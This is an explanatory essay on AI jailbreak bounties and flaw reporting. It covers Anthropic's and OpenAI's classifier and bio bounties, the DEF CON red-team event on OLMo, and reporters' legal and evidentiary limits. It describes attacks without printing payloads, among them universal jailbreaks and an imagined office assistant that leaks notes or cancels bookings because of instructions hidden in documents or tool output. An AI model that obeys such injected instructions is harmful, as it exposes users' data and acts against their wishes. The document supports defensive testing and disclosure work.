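The choice of questions also affected the outcome. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question, but only four passed the hardest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest one, someone might well have won the full reward.

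One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found a mistake in the software around the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues attribute the result to the deployment, not the classifiers. That distinction helps engineers repair the system, but an attacker would benefit from either fault.

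Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading checklist. Many of the high-scoring outputs they read contained the expected terms but too little context for anyone to act on them. Anthropic therefore probably paid for some answers that were less dangerous than their scores indicated. This matters less for a bounty, where the vendor loses some money, than for a study that uses the scores to measure danger.

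### Later rounds

Anthropic opened a similar test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two.

Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to adapt the technique for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two participants also got detailed answers to every question, but their techniques didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass every level. It rewarded the other two as well and paid $55,000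 in all.

The demo also tested the automatic grader, which refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result if graded again. Most affected users reran the grader. Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded the submissions of two users who had passed question 7 but not question 8. With $20,000 at stake, even a small error rate justifies manually checking submissions that narrowly failed.

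In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a newer version of the classifiers, which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that round ended, participants moved to a program for the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks exposed information about biological threats.

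*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from several later rounds of eight questions each. It counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack passes on more than five of the eight. The pass mark for each question is again half the unguarded model's score.

| Safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
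| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Four attacks on the earlier design succeeded on all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the single classifier succeeded on all eight, after 100 hours.

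The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one finding. If the earlier design and the production version were equally hard to break, and the 14 findings were spread at random across the queries, the production version would have one or none of them about 15% of the time. The evidence is probably even weaker than that, because one skilled participant may account for several findings, so the queries aren't independent. The rewards and questions also differed, which makes the comparison harder.

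For the last two safeguards, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal attacks than for narrow ones, and added a 5% multiplier for each additional answer at least three-quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the reports.

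Anthropic now accepts submissions to the program at any time. It gives the people it admits a set of biological questions and free access to a test version of its most advanced public model, with the same classifiers. It still pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, and sets the amount at its sole discretion on a sliding scale based on the submission's detail and accuracy.

Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal the questions, the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's account of what participants found.

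### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI handles some kinds of jailbreak in private campaigns, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes. The first biology campaign, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), began in July 2025. It covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks, and used ten questions about biological and chemical safety.

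OpenAI invited testers from a list of people it already trusted and also took applications, which had to include a record of relevant work and a 150-word plan. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several different prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the ten questions and the rewards. A single prompt had to work on every question "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". A clean chat has no earlier turns, so the tester can't prepare the model with a long conversation and then report only the last message. The result is also easier to check, because a reviewer can paste the prompt into a new chat.

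The second half of the condition presumably means that the attempt must not trigger OpenAI's moderation system, which might otherwise block the answer or flag the account. OpenAI doesn't specify how many attempts a tester may make at each question, or whether a prompt that works once in five clean chats counts. It also doesn't explain in its published terms how it grades an answer, so a tester can't tell from them how much detail is enough.

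The rules for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions from ten to five and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex. The top reward remained $25,000, but the $10,000 award for using several prompts was no longer listed. If the questions were equally hard and a prompt worked on each 80% of the time, it would clear all five about 33% of the time and all ten about 11% of the time. However, OpenAI may have chosen five harder questions.

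In July 2026 OpenAI turned this campaign into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. The program covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward, and the company tells participants directly when the scope changes. The wording of the July announcement seems to include GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI didn't release that model until September.

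| Program | Questions | Top reward | Announced outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 10 | $15,000 | 183 active participants, no universal jailbreak, $95,000 paid |
| Anthropic public demo, February 2025 | 8 | $20,000 | 339 participants, one universal jailbreak, $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic continuing program, March 2026 | Shared with participants only | $35,000 | No total in the program's rules |
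| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onward, July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000 | None in the announcement |

OpenAI's announcements don't give the number of participants, reports or winners in the earlier rounds. Participants can't supply these numbers either, because the non-disclosure agreements for the 2025 and GPT-5.5 campaigns cover every prompt, output, finding and communication. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, or because it wanted more people to try.

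### From cropped photos to a whole model

An earlier example of the statistical approach came in 2021, when Twitter opened a small bounty at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, on the software that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. Entrants had to demonstrate the software's behaviour and explain who might be harmed and how. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered pictures of faces and found that the software tended to favour younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned versions, a preference that no single cropped photo could have shown.

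In August 2024 the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, also at DEF CON, applied a similar idea to OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened prompts and answers for harmful content.

The event's organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope defined in the card counted as a flaw. The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, with WildGuard to prevent harmful uses. McGregor and colleagues say these claims were deliberately lofty and unachievable, which gave participants plenty to disprove.

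A report had to describe a significant flaw, support it with evidence, and show that the behaviour contradicted the model card. Participants collected prompts and outputs, usually through a web page run by the security company Dreadnode, and then argued in writing that the collection showed a violation. They sent the report to reviewers through Bugcrowd. More technical participants could package their data in a standard format from the UK AI Safety Institute, but most successful reports came through the web page.

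The system recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't report only the attempts in which the model had failed.

### Two days at the reviewers' table

Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports. The review panel came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. Its members sat in the room, where participants could argue with them, and volunteers helped participants make their case.

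McGregor and colleagues describe each review as a small peer review. The panel couldn't give all 200 reports that much attention, so it began with quick checks and went deeper only if a report passed them. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant. The most common fault was a proof of concept for a well-known type of failure, with no evidence that the failure was systematic.

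Participants with a security background found this frustrating, because one working example is enough to prove most software bugs. During the first day, the panel began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People then produced many individual jailbreaks, so at the end of the day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. After that, a jailbreak had to show a more general failure and compete for the $500 award.

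One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, started with single jailbreaks and objected to both the original standard and the later change. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The remaining $350 would match seven $50 awards. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have continued without the small payments.

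Another participant, the policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, a use the model card seemed to allow, and that some of the advice was wrong or invented. The Allen Institute had ruled out legal advice in a different document, which participants had not received. The panel responded by adding the exclusion to the model card.

The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, nearly a third of it to the security engineer. McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports. If every payment apart from the $1,000 bonus was either $50 or $500, the panel made between 20 and 110 awards.

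### What the organisers learned

The organisers had prepared the event in three months with four separate pieces of software, and participants needed a lot of help in person. McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template and public examples of successful reports, so people can see what reviewers want. They also suggest a reputation system, because spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

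Participants most wanted the event's software to include a tool for labelling outputs by hand. Someone who claims that a filter misses a fifth of threatening messages has to decide whether each message is threatening. The software had no place to record those decisions, so participants described them in free text. On balance, the automatic scoring tools added confusion.

Reviewers had trouble with the same decisions, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on how the user intends to use it or which country the user lives in. Some reports also required knowledge of law or chemistry. The panel had experts to consult, but McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor without suitable reviewers should consider excluding the use and training the model to refuse it.

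They also found that reports about "the model" could concern how the system's parts were connected. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo sometimes failed to follow. This design was more permissive than the panel had expected, and participants couldn't see it. As in Anthropic's first bounty, a test of a safeguard also exposed a fault in the software around it.

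The legal-advice case shows a limit of using documentation as the standard, which is that the vendor can resolve a report by promising less. A new line on the model card warns responsible users, but it doesn't stop OLMo from inventing a court case for someone who hasn't read the card. McGregor and colleagues suggest that vendors could list the uses they support, with evidence for each, and the uses they rule out. A vendor would then have to justify a broad claim before a reporter disproved it.

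Shayne Longpre, a co-author of the study, later continued some of this work by helping to build the FLARE-AI reporting system. Payment has mostly followed the other design, the fixed challenge. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their fixed challenges permanent, while their public bounties still exclude most of the failures that a report to the DEF CON panel might document.

### What each kind of proof can establish

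A fixed challenge suits a vendor worried about a narrow and severe danger. Few people would dispute that a chatbot should refuse the questions in a biological weapons test, so the reviewer doesn't have to settle what counts as harmful. Everyone faces the same questions, and the vendor can reuse successful prompts to test later models. OpenAI says it tests GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from previous testing, though it doesn't specify whether any came from the bounties.

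A winning prompt may not be universal. If the test questions were a random sample of all the dangerous questions in a field, a prompt that worked on only 74% of the field's questions would still succeed on all ten test questions about 5% of the time. With five test questions, a prompt that worked on only 55% would succeed on all of them about as often. Such a prompt would still be dangerous enough to deserve a reward, but the vendor would be wrong to conclude that it defeats the safeguards on every dangerous question in the field.

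Drawing conclusions from a bounty is riskier when nobody wins. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This matters because vendors also use these programs to justify releasing a model. Anthropic, for example, includes red-teaming through its bounty when it analyzes whether its safeguards for more dangerous models work.

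A statistical report can reveal problems the vendor didn't think to ask about. Take the translation tool that turns "the doctor" into a man, and suppose its vendor promises in the documentation to preserve neutral wording at least 95% of the time. A reporter translates 200 sentences about different jobs and finds that the tool adds a gender to 38 of them, or 19%. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 25%, well above the 5% the vendor allowed for.

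If the reporter filled her test sentences with jobs that she expected to cause trouble, the 19% doesn't describe ordinary use. A complete log would show that she hadn't left out any results, but not that her list of jobs was fair. She could draw the jobs at random from a national list of occupations and publish her list before testing. She would also need a rule for languages in which every word for "doctor" has a gender. Many security researchers have never had to design a sample like this, and the DEF CON participants needed two days of coaching to begin.

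Without the 95% promise, the vendor could reply that 19% is normal. Most vendors publish benchmark scores but don't state what error rate a customer should accept, so the reporter often has to argue for a standard before she can show that the tool doesn't meet it. Twitter's entrants had to do something similar when they explained why a cropping preference was harmful.

A vendor could combine the two methods by keeping some questions secret. After a reporter's prompt works on the published set, staff would try it on another 30 questions from the same field and pay according to the share the model answers. The reporter wouldn't need to design a sample, and the vendor would learn how far the weakness extends.

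## What may a reporter do, and keep, to obtain proof?

A stranger's private note would be the most convincing evidence that Heron, the imaginary office assistant, can leak any user's private notes. To get one, the researcher would have to share her picnic rota with the stranger and wait for Heron to read it. That would cause the harm she is trying to prove, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all forbid it.

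### Your own accounts, and no more than proof needs

A reporter can usually prove the same thing with her own accounts. The December 2024 version of Microsoft's Copilot rules bans access to any data that isn't wholly the researcher's. It also encourages researchers to create a small number of test accounts or trial tenants (a tenant is one organization's separate area in a shared cloud service) and show that one can reach another's data. The researcher did this with Heron by planting PLUM-7731-KETTLE in one account and reading it from the other.

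OpenAI lets researchers interact only with their own accounts unless it authorizes something else, and Anthropic bans attacks that would compromise anyone else's account. Neither makes an exception for a colleague who consents, so a reporter who wants to show that a failure isn't limited to one account has to open more accounts herself.

Programs limit how far a reporter may take a working attack. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a weakness beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. Microsoft gives the example of SQL injection, which slips commands into a database query. A researcher may prove that she has administrator access to the database, but she may not run `xp_cmdshell`, which passes commands to the operating system.

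This can conflict with the reward rules, since programs pay more for worse harm. Under Google's February 2025 rules, a reporter who is unsure how to show severity without snooping should submit the report at once, and the panel will consider the maximum impact. Google says it routinely pays more for good reports when the reporter missed part of the impact or couldn't fully analyse it. This policy can be reconciled with Google's refusal to credit theoretical impact if the reporter must show one valid attack and Google's staff then work out how far it could go. A reporter who knows only about the refusal might keep looking for proof of greater harm.

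OpenAI's safety bounty presents a harder case because it accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's website "at scale". If the agent could fill in a support form without limit, ten thousand submissions would prove the scale but overwhelm the support staff. A few dozen, with a log showing that nothing slowed them down, seems a sensible compromise, but OpenAI's announcement gives no number.

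| Program | If other people's data appears | Automated traffic | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty (May 2026) | Retain none of it, and report the access | No tools that generate substantial traffic | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2025) | Stop, report immediately, delete all copies | No disruption of systems | After authorization, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
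| Microsoft Copilot bounty (December 2024) | Stop and contact Microsoft | No automated testing that generates significant traffic | Under coordinated disclosure |
| Google general bounty (February 2025) | Never try to access it | Discourages tools that generate very significant traffic | After reasonable advance notice |

### Repeated trials look like an attack

A reporter may need 100 trials to establish a success rate, but none of these programs gives a number for "significant" or "substantial" traffic. If each Heron run takes five requests, 100 runs take 500. Spread over an hour, that is about one request every seven seconds, which would add very little to the load on a large hosted service.

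The pattern of a reporter's tests is more likely to cause trouble than their volume, because a script that uploads the same malicious file 100 times behaves much like an attacker. Google recommends using a dedicated test account and doesn't guarantee that it will restore an account disabled because of testing. Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that appears malicious. If the vendor blocks the account after 40 of the 100 trials, the reporter can't run the other 60 and may lose access to the earlier conversations, so she should save the log of each trial as she goes.

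Some programs ban automation. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a survey by the maker of a security testing tool, running a scanner when a program's policy forbids automated tools breaks HackerOne's code of conduct, however good the finding is, and a third offence brings a permanent ban. It is unclear whether a twenty-line script that repeats one prompt counts as an automated tool, so a careful reporter would ask first. Doing the runs by hand, at four minutes each, would take nearly seven hours.

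One of Google's price examples is a cross-site scripting flaw that an attacker can exploit only after a million web requests, for which an exceptional report would earn $300. A reporter could hardly send that many requests without generating the traffic that Google discourages, so a sound argument from fewer requests is presumably enough. For a rare AI failure, the reporter could likewise submit the input file with results from a modest number of trials and let the vendor run the rest on its own systems.

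### Services that belong to someone else

Agents often use other companies' services, and many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. OpenAI accepts reports about these connections but requires any testing of MCP risks to comply with the third parties' terms of service.

Suppose Heron can manage restaurant bookings through a booking company's MCP server, and a line hidden in a restaurant's listing makes it cancel the user's booking. To show this on the live service, the researcher would have to plant the line in a real listing, which would probably break the booking company's terms, and Heron's maker can't give her permission to do that.

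She could instead write a small MCP server of her own, fill it with invented bookings and put the instruction in its output. That would show that Heron follows instructions returned by a tool, but not that the booking company lets outsiders put them in its listings, and she should say so in her report.

A browser agent is harder to contain because it chooses some of the pages it visits. If it leaves the researcher's test page with the injected instruction still in its context, it may follow that instruction on a real shop's website. Restricting the agent to pages she hosts avoids this but makes the test less realistic.

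A web address doesn't always show who owns a system. Google warns that vendors or partners may operate some Google-branded services, and that it can't authorize tests on their behalf. It also doesn't authorize tests of applications that customers run on Google Cloud. Where Google controls the integration but not the underlying application, it normally pays $100 to $500. Anthropic's earlier unpaid program excluded systems run by third parties, even at Anthropic's own web addresses.

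### Private data in the evidence

Planted data protects other people only if the reporter planned the test. Someone who finds the Heron leak during ordinary work may have a session log full of clients' names and draft contracts.

If the log contains another user's data, the rules leave the reporter with little to submit. OpenAI asks her to delete every copy, and Anthropic doesn't allow her to keep any. She can still describe what appeared ("four lines of a stranger's invoice, in turn 12") and give the conversation ID and time. The vendor can then find the session in its own records, if it kept them, without receiving another copy of the invoice.

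OpenAI's deletion rule also covers the company's own confidential data, which makes the rule hard to reconcile with the safety bounty. The safety bounty accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, and SecurityWeek reports that it follows the security bounty's rules with several additions. Unless one of the additions makes an exception, a reporter should stop at the first such output. But the top reward is for issues that reproduce consistently, which she can't show with one output.

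When the private data is the reporter's own, or her employer's, she can redact it. Black boxes and "[REMOVED]" are fine in a screenshot but risky in a file that a reviewer will feed to the model, because the changed text may change the model's behaviour. Realistic substitutes work better:

1. Replace each private detail with an invented one of the same kind and similar length, so that "Dr Okafor, Tuesday 9:40" becomes "Dr Jensen, Tuesday 9:40".
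2. Use the same substitute everywhere, so that a reviewer can follow a name from the document to the tool call and into the leaked comment.
3. Leave the attack text, the order of turns, the times and the identifiers alone. Remove passwords and access tokens completely.
4. Run the redacted version in a new session, and report its success rate separately from the original's.

If the failure disappears after step 4, one of the removed details probably mattered, or the behaviour was rare to begin with. The reporter can restore the details one at a time in a private test account to find out which. A conversation ID may still lead the vendor's staff to the unredacted session, so a reporter who includes one should assume that the staff can read all of it.

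### Evidence that is illegal to hold

Redaction and test accounts don't help when the output itself is illegal. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, which image and video models may generate. Longpre and colleagues class these as strict liability cases, in which a person can be guilty whatever their intentions. A reporter may commit a crime just by possessing or submitting documentary evidence.

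The usual advice about proof is dangerous here, because a reporter may commit an offence each time she saves the output, records her screen or attaches the file. To measure a success rate, she would have to try to produce more of the material.

Longpre and colleagues looked for guidance on reporting illegal content in 12 existing reporting systems and credited only one, the AI Incident Database, with providing it. They also note that Google's bounty program directs researchers to its separate process for reporting such content. In their own system, FLARE-AI, reporters are asked near the start whether the report involves illegal content. Those who answer yes see guidance on the appropriate authorities and can't continue with an ordinary submission.

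A vendor can add a question like this with almost no effort. It also protects the vendor's reviewers, who would otherwise open the attachment without knowing what it contained.

### What a safe harbor promises

Under anti-hacking laws, whether a test is a crime usually depends on whether the system's owner authorized it. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that companies can adopt, therefore declares good-faith security research to be authorized. A company that adopts it also waives any conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue the researcher or report her. If someone else takes legal action against her, the company will take steps to make it known that she acted in good faith. The promise applies only while the company's program is active, and she must make a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines.

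The company and the researcher may then disagree about what good faith means. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research but decides "in our sole determination" whether the research qualifies. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, instead says the two sides should try to agree, and look to common practice if they can't. HackerOne also rules out withdrawing protection retroactively.

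Anthropic's unpaid program carried HackerOne's Gold Standard mark, though the program's own text left the decision to Anthropic. In HackerOne's record of the current bounty policy, the field for that mark is blank, which may only mean that nobody filled it in. A program without the mark may still make a legal promise, since companies can write their own, as Anthropic has.

No vendor can make promises for other companies. If Heron's maker forwards a report to the developer of the underlying model, the developer could in principle object to the testing. GitHub reduces this risk by sharing a report's substance with an affected company only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher, and it shares her name only with her written permission. Anthropic also protects a reporter's name, but anyone who submits a report gives Anthropic the right to share the details with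 third parties as needed.

A vendor's promise does not bind prosecutors either. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A researcher in France would also have to consider French law.

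### Does the promise cover safety research?

The Gold Standard protects people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability". It may not protect someone testing whether a translation tool defaults to male doctors, or whether a chatbot will write forbidden insults, because these may not count as security flaws or vulnerabilities.

In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* assessed seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside research. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the paper, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, describes companies blocking safety research through their terms of service or suspending researchers who reported flaws. The paper called on developers to adopt safe harbors voluntarily. In June 2024, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to create one by law.

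By November 2025, OpenAI's security bounty rules promised safe harbor for research on model issues, including jailbreaks, although the program didn't pay for them. Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks by email, but its safe harbor covers researching and disclosing "vulnerabilities" under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is less clear whether jailbreak research is protected.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a second standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It covers research such as probing a model's behaviour, bypassing its safeguards and looking for unintended outputs. Adopters agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers against third-party claims over authorized work. The exemptions could matter most, because a jailbreak tester is probably more likely to lose an account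 than to be sued. The text applies only to AI systems the adopter owns or controls, so it wouldn't help with the restaurant bookings.

HackerOne enables the Gold Standard by default for new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Adoption is hard to judge. The launch announcement lists Anthropic, Uber and General Motors as HackerOne customers, but not as adopters of the AI version, and Anthropic's May 2026 record left the field for it blank. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, where HackerOne's framework isn't available. A researcher can check a program's HackerOne page for a badge before she starts. The badge doesn't change the program's scope, so a company may legally permit a jailbreak test and still pay nothing for the result.

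### Keeping the evidence secret

Once a reporter has her proof, she usually can't show it to anyone else. Anthropic's public bounty forbids her to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until she has written confirmation from the company. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for itself. OpenAI aims for 90 days but doesn't guarantee it.

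These duties also affect how she gathers evidence. Asking a friend to repeat the test would give the result some independent support, but it would disclose the finding to a third party. Pasting the session log into another company's chatbot to tidy the write-up might also count as disclosure.

Many AI weaknesses affect several products. Anthropic allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations and promises never to restrict this. The researcher could send her rota to the maker of another assistant that leaks in the same way, provided she doesn't mention that it also works on Claude. The second company would then miss a useful clue that the weakness probably isn't specific to its own product.

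Delaying publication weakens the evidence more for AI than for ordinary software, because outsiders can't install an old version of a hosted model as they can with curl. If Heron's maker authorizes publication after 90 days, it may have replaced the model twice by then, and outsiders will have only the reporter's logs and recording as evidence. A vendor could solve this by publicly confirming that its records match the report, including the date, the model version and the number of successful runs.

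Secrecy is easy to justify before a fix, when a published input file would let anyone repeat the attack. The case for secrecy is weaker once the vendor has blocked the attack and tested variations of it. A reporter who tires of waiting should choose her words carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold safe harbor from anyone who uses extortion or threats, and an angry email about going public could look like a threat.

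## How much proof can a program ask for before good reports are lost?

The sufficient report on Heron, the imaginary office assistant, had eleven items. One of them required twenty trials of four minutes each, so the trials alone took the researcher 80 minutes. A professional bug hunter may accept that, but an accountant who finds a stranger's invoice in a Heron summary has other work to do. If the form calls for a success rate, she may close it without telling Heron's maker what she saw.

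The bad reports that programs receive multiplied in 2025. A vendor under that pressure sees the benefit of asking for more proof much more clearly than the harm, because it can count the bad reports that arrive but not the reports that people gave up on.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues examined the reporters' side of the problem in the FLARE-AI study, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security coordinators and public databases of AI failures. They counted each system's required and total fields, and checked which of nearly 30 kinds of information it collected. The table shows eight of the 12, along with the form the team built. A range means that some fields appear only after certain answers.

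| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| OpenAI content report | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Google AI program | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA incident report | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
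| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields on a form is a rough guide to how much work it takes to fill in. OpenAI's seven fields on Bugcrowd cover more kinds of information than Anthropic's nine to twenty, partly because one free-text box can hold several kinds. A single field for reproduction steps might take a minute or an afternoon. Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic has since closed its unpaid program, so Anthropic's current form may differ.

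Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine from AI developers, 14 academic researchers and three from bounty platforms. Reporters wanted short forms with few required fields, while recipients wanted more detail, such as the model version and access route, which most forms don't ask for separately. Developers also wanted to know the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

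The developers also asked for a better way to identify the session than a text box, such as a link that the product generates automatically, which would help both sides. The accountant probably doesn't know which model version wrote her summary, but Heron's servers might have recorded it. A "report this" button that attached a session link could give the vendor more information than a long form would, and she would only have to click it.

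Reporting takes more work when a flaw affects several companies. A researcher whose hidden instruction works on products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to fill in at least 17 required fields across three forms. Longpre and colleagues think this duplication probably reduces reporting. If the researcher stops after one form, the other companies may never hear about the flaw, because there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

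### A shorter form with more recipients

FLARE-AI has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. One diverts reports about illegal material, and the others ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which questions follow, so a person reporting an accidental failure doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

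The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once, choosing from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's content and converts the report into formats that organizations such as CERT/CC already use. It keeps no copy of the report by default.

None of the six required fields is for proof, and session identifiers, reproduction steps, statistical results and evidence files are all optional. The accountant could therefore report the invoice in a few minutes, but someone who had asked a chatbot to invent a flaw could file a report just as quickly. Evidence did become easier to present after the consultation. Security researchers disliked having to explain every attachment in the main text, so each uploaded file now has its own description. The Heron researcher could label one file "rota with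 hidden instruction" and the other "same rota, instruction removed".

A report with structured fields can still be unclear. In the study's own sample report, the field for the affected system lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the results in the description come from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A recipient who sorted reports by that field could miss which models the reporter had measured.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Some terms confused them, and some questions had no "unknown" option for people who couldn't answer. The team fixed these problems, but the study gives no completion times or dropout rates and doesn't compare the form with another. Longpre and colleagues write in an appendix that showing only relevant questions reduces abandonment, but they give no measurement. They leave the form's effect on reporting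 rates and triage speed to future work. The testers also had a flaw to report and had agreed to take part, so they were much less likely to give up than the accountant.

Easy distribution also creates work for recipients. If a reporter sends one false report to ten organizations, ten reviewers may have to read it. The security researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that detects duplicates by meaning instead of exact wording.

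### What the flood looked like

Curl has the best public record of how AI affected a review queue. In a February 2026 talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about one security report in six used to describe a real flaw, and that the share had since dropped to one in 20 or 30. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives a similar estimate of under 5% for 2025. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

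Stenberg suspected people were doing it for the money. Curl paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and he said every report came labelled critical. The project stopped paying at the end of January. It moved its reports to GitHub for a while, then returned to HackerOne in March without rewards.

Report quality recovered quickly. In April, Stenberg estimated in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If his estimates are right, curl was receiving confirmed vulnerabilities at more than six times the 2025 rate.

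Better AI tools seem a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of payments, though the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. When someone asked Stenberg online what the project had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He had written in early February that stopping the bounty might not make much difference. A member of his audience that month came from a project that had never paid for bugs, yet had seen a 600% increase in such reports.

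Curl's workload kept growing even as the invented bugs disappeared. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In a later post, Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines. Pinggy (2026), a company blog, says curl planned to accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Pinggy blames false reports for the break, but Stenberg's own posts from that spring onward describe the problem as too many credible ones. A stricter proof rule would do little to reduce the number of credible reports.

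Bounty platforms noticed the change later than curl did. In TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*, from 2025, Bugcrowd's founder Casey Ellis reported 500 more submissions a week but no significant spike in low-quality ones. In *Needle problem?*, from October 2026, however, Ellis writes that AI cut the effort of sending a report to almost nothing, and that good and bad reports both increased tenfold. He gives this as a general observation, not as Bugcrowd's own count. A tenfold rise in both would leave the share of good reports unchanged, but a review team would need ten times as many hours to read all the reports.

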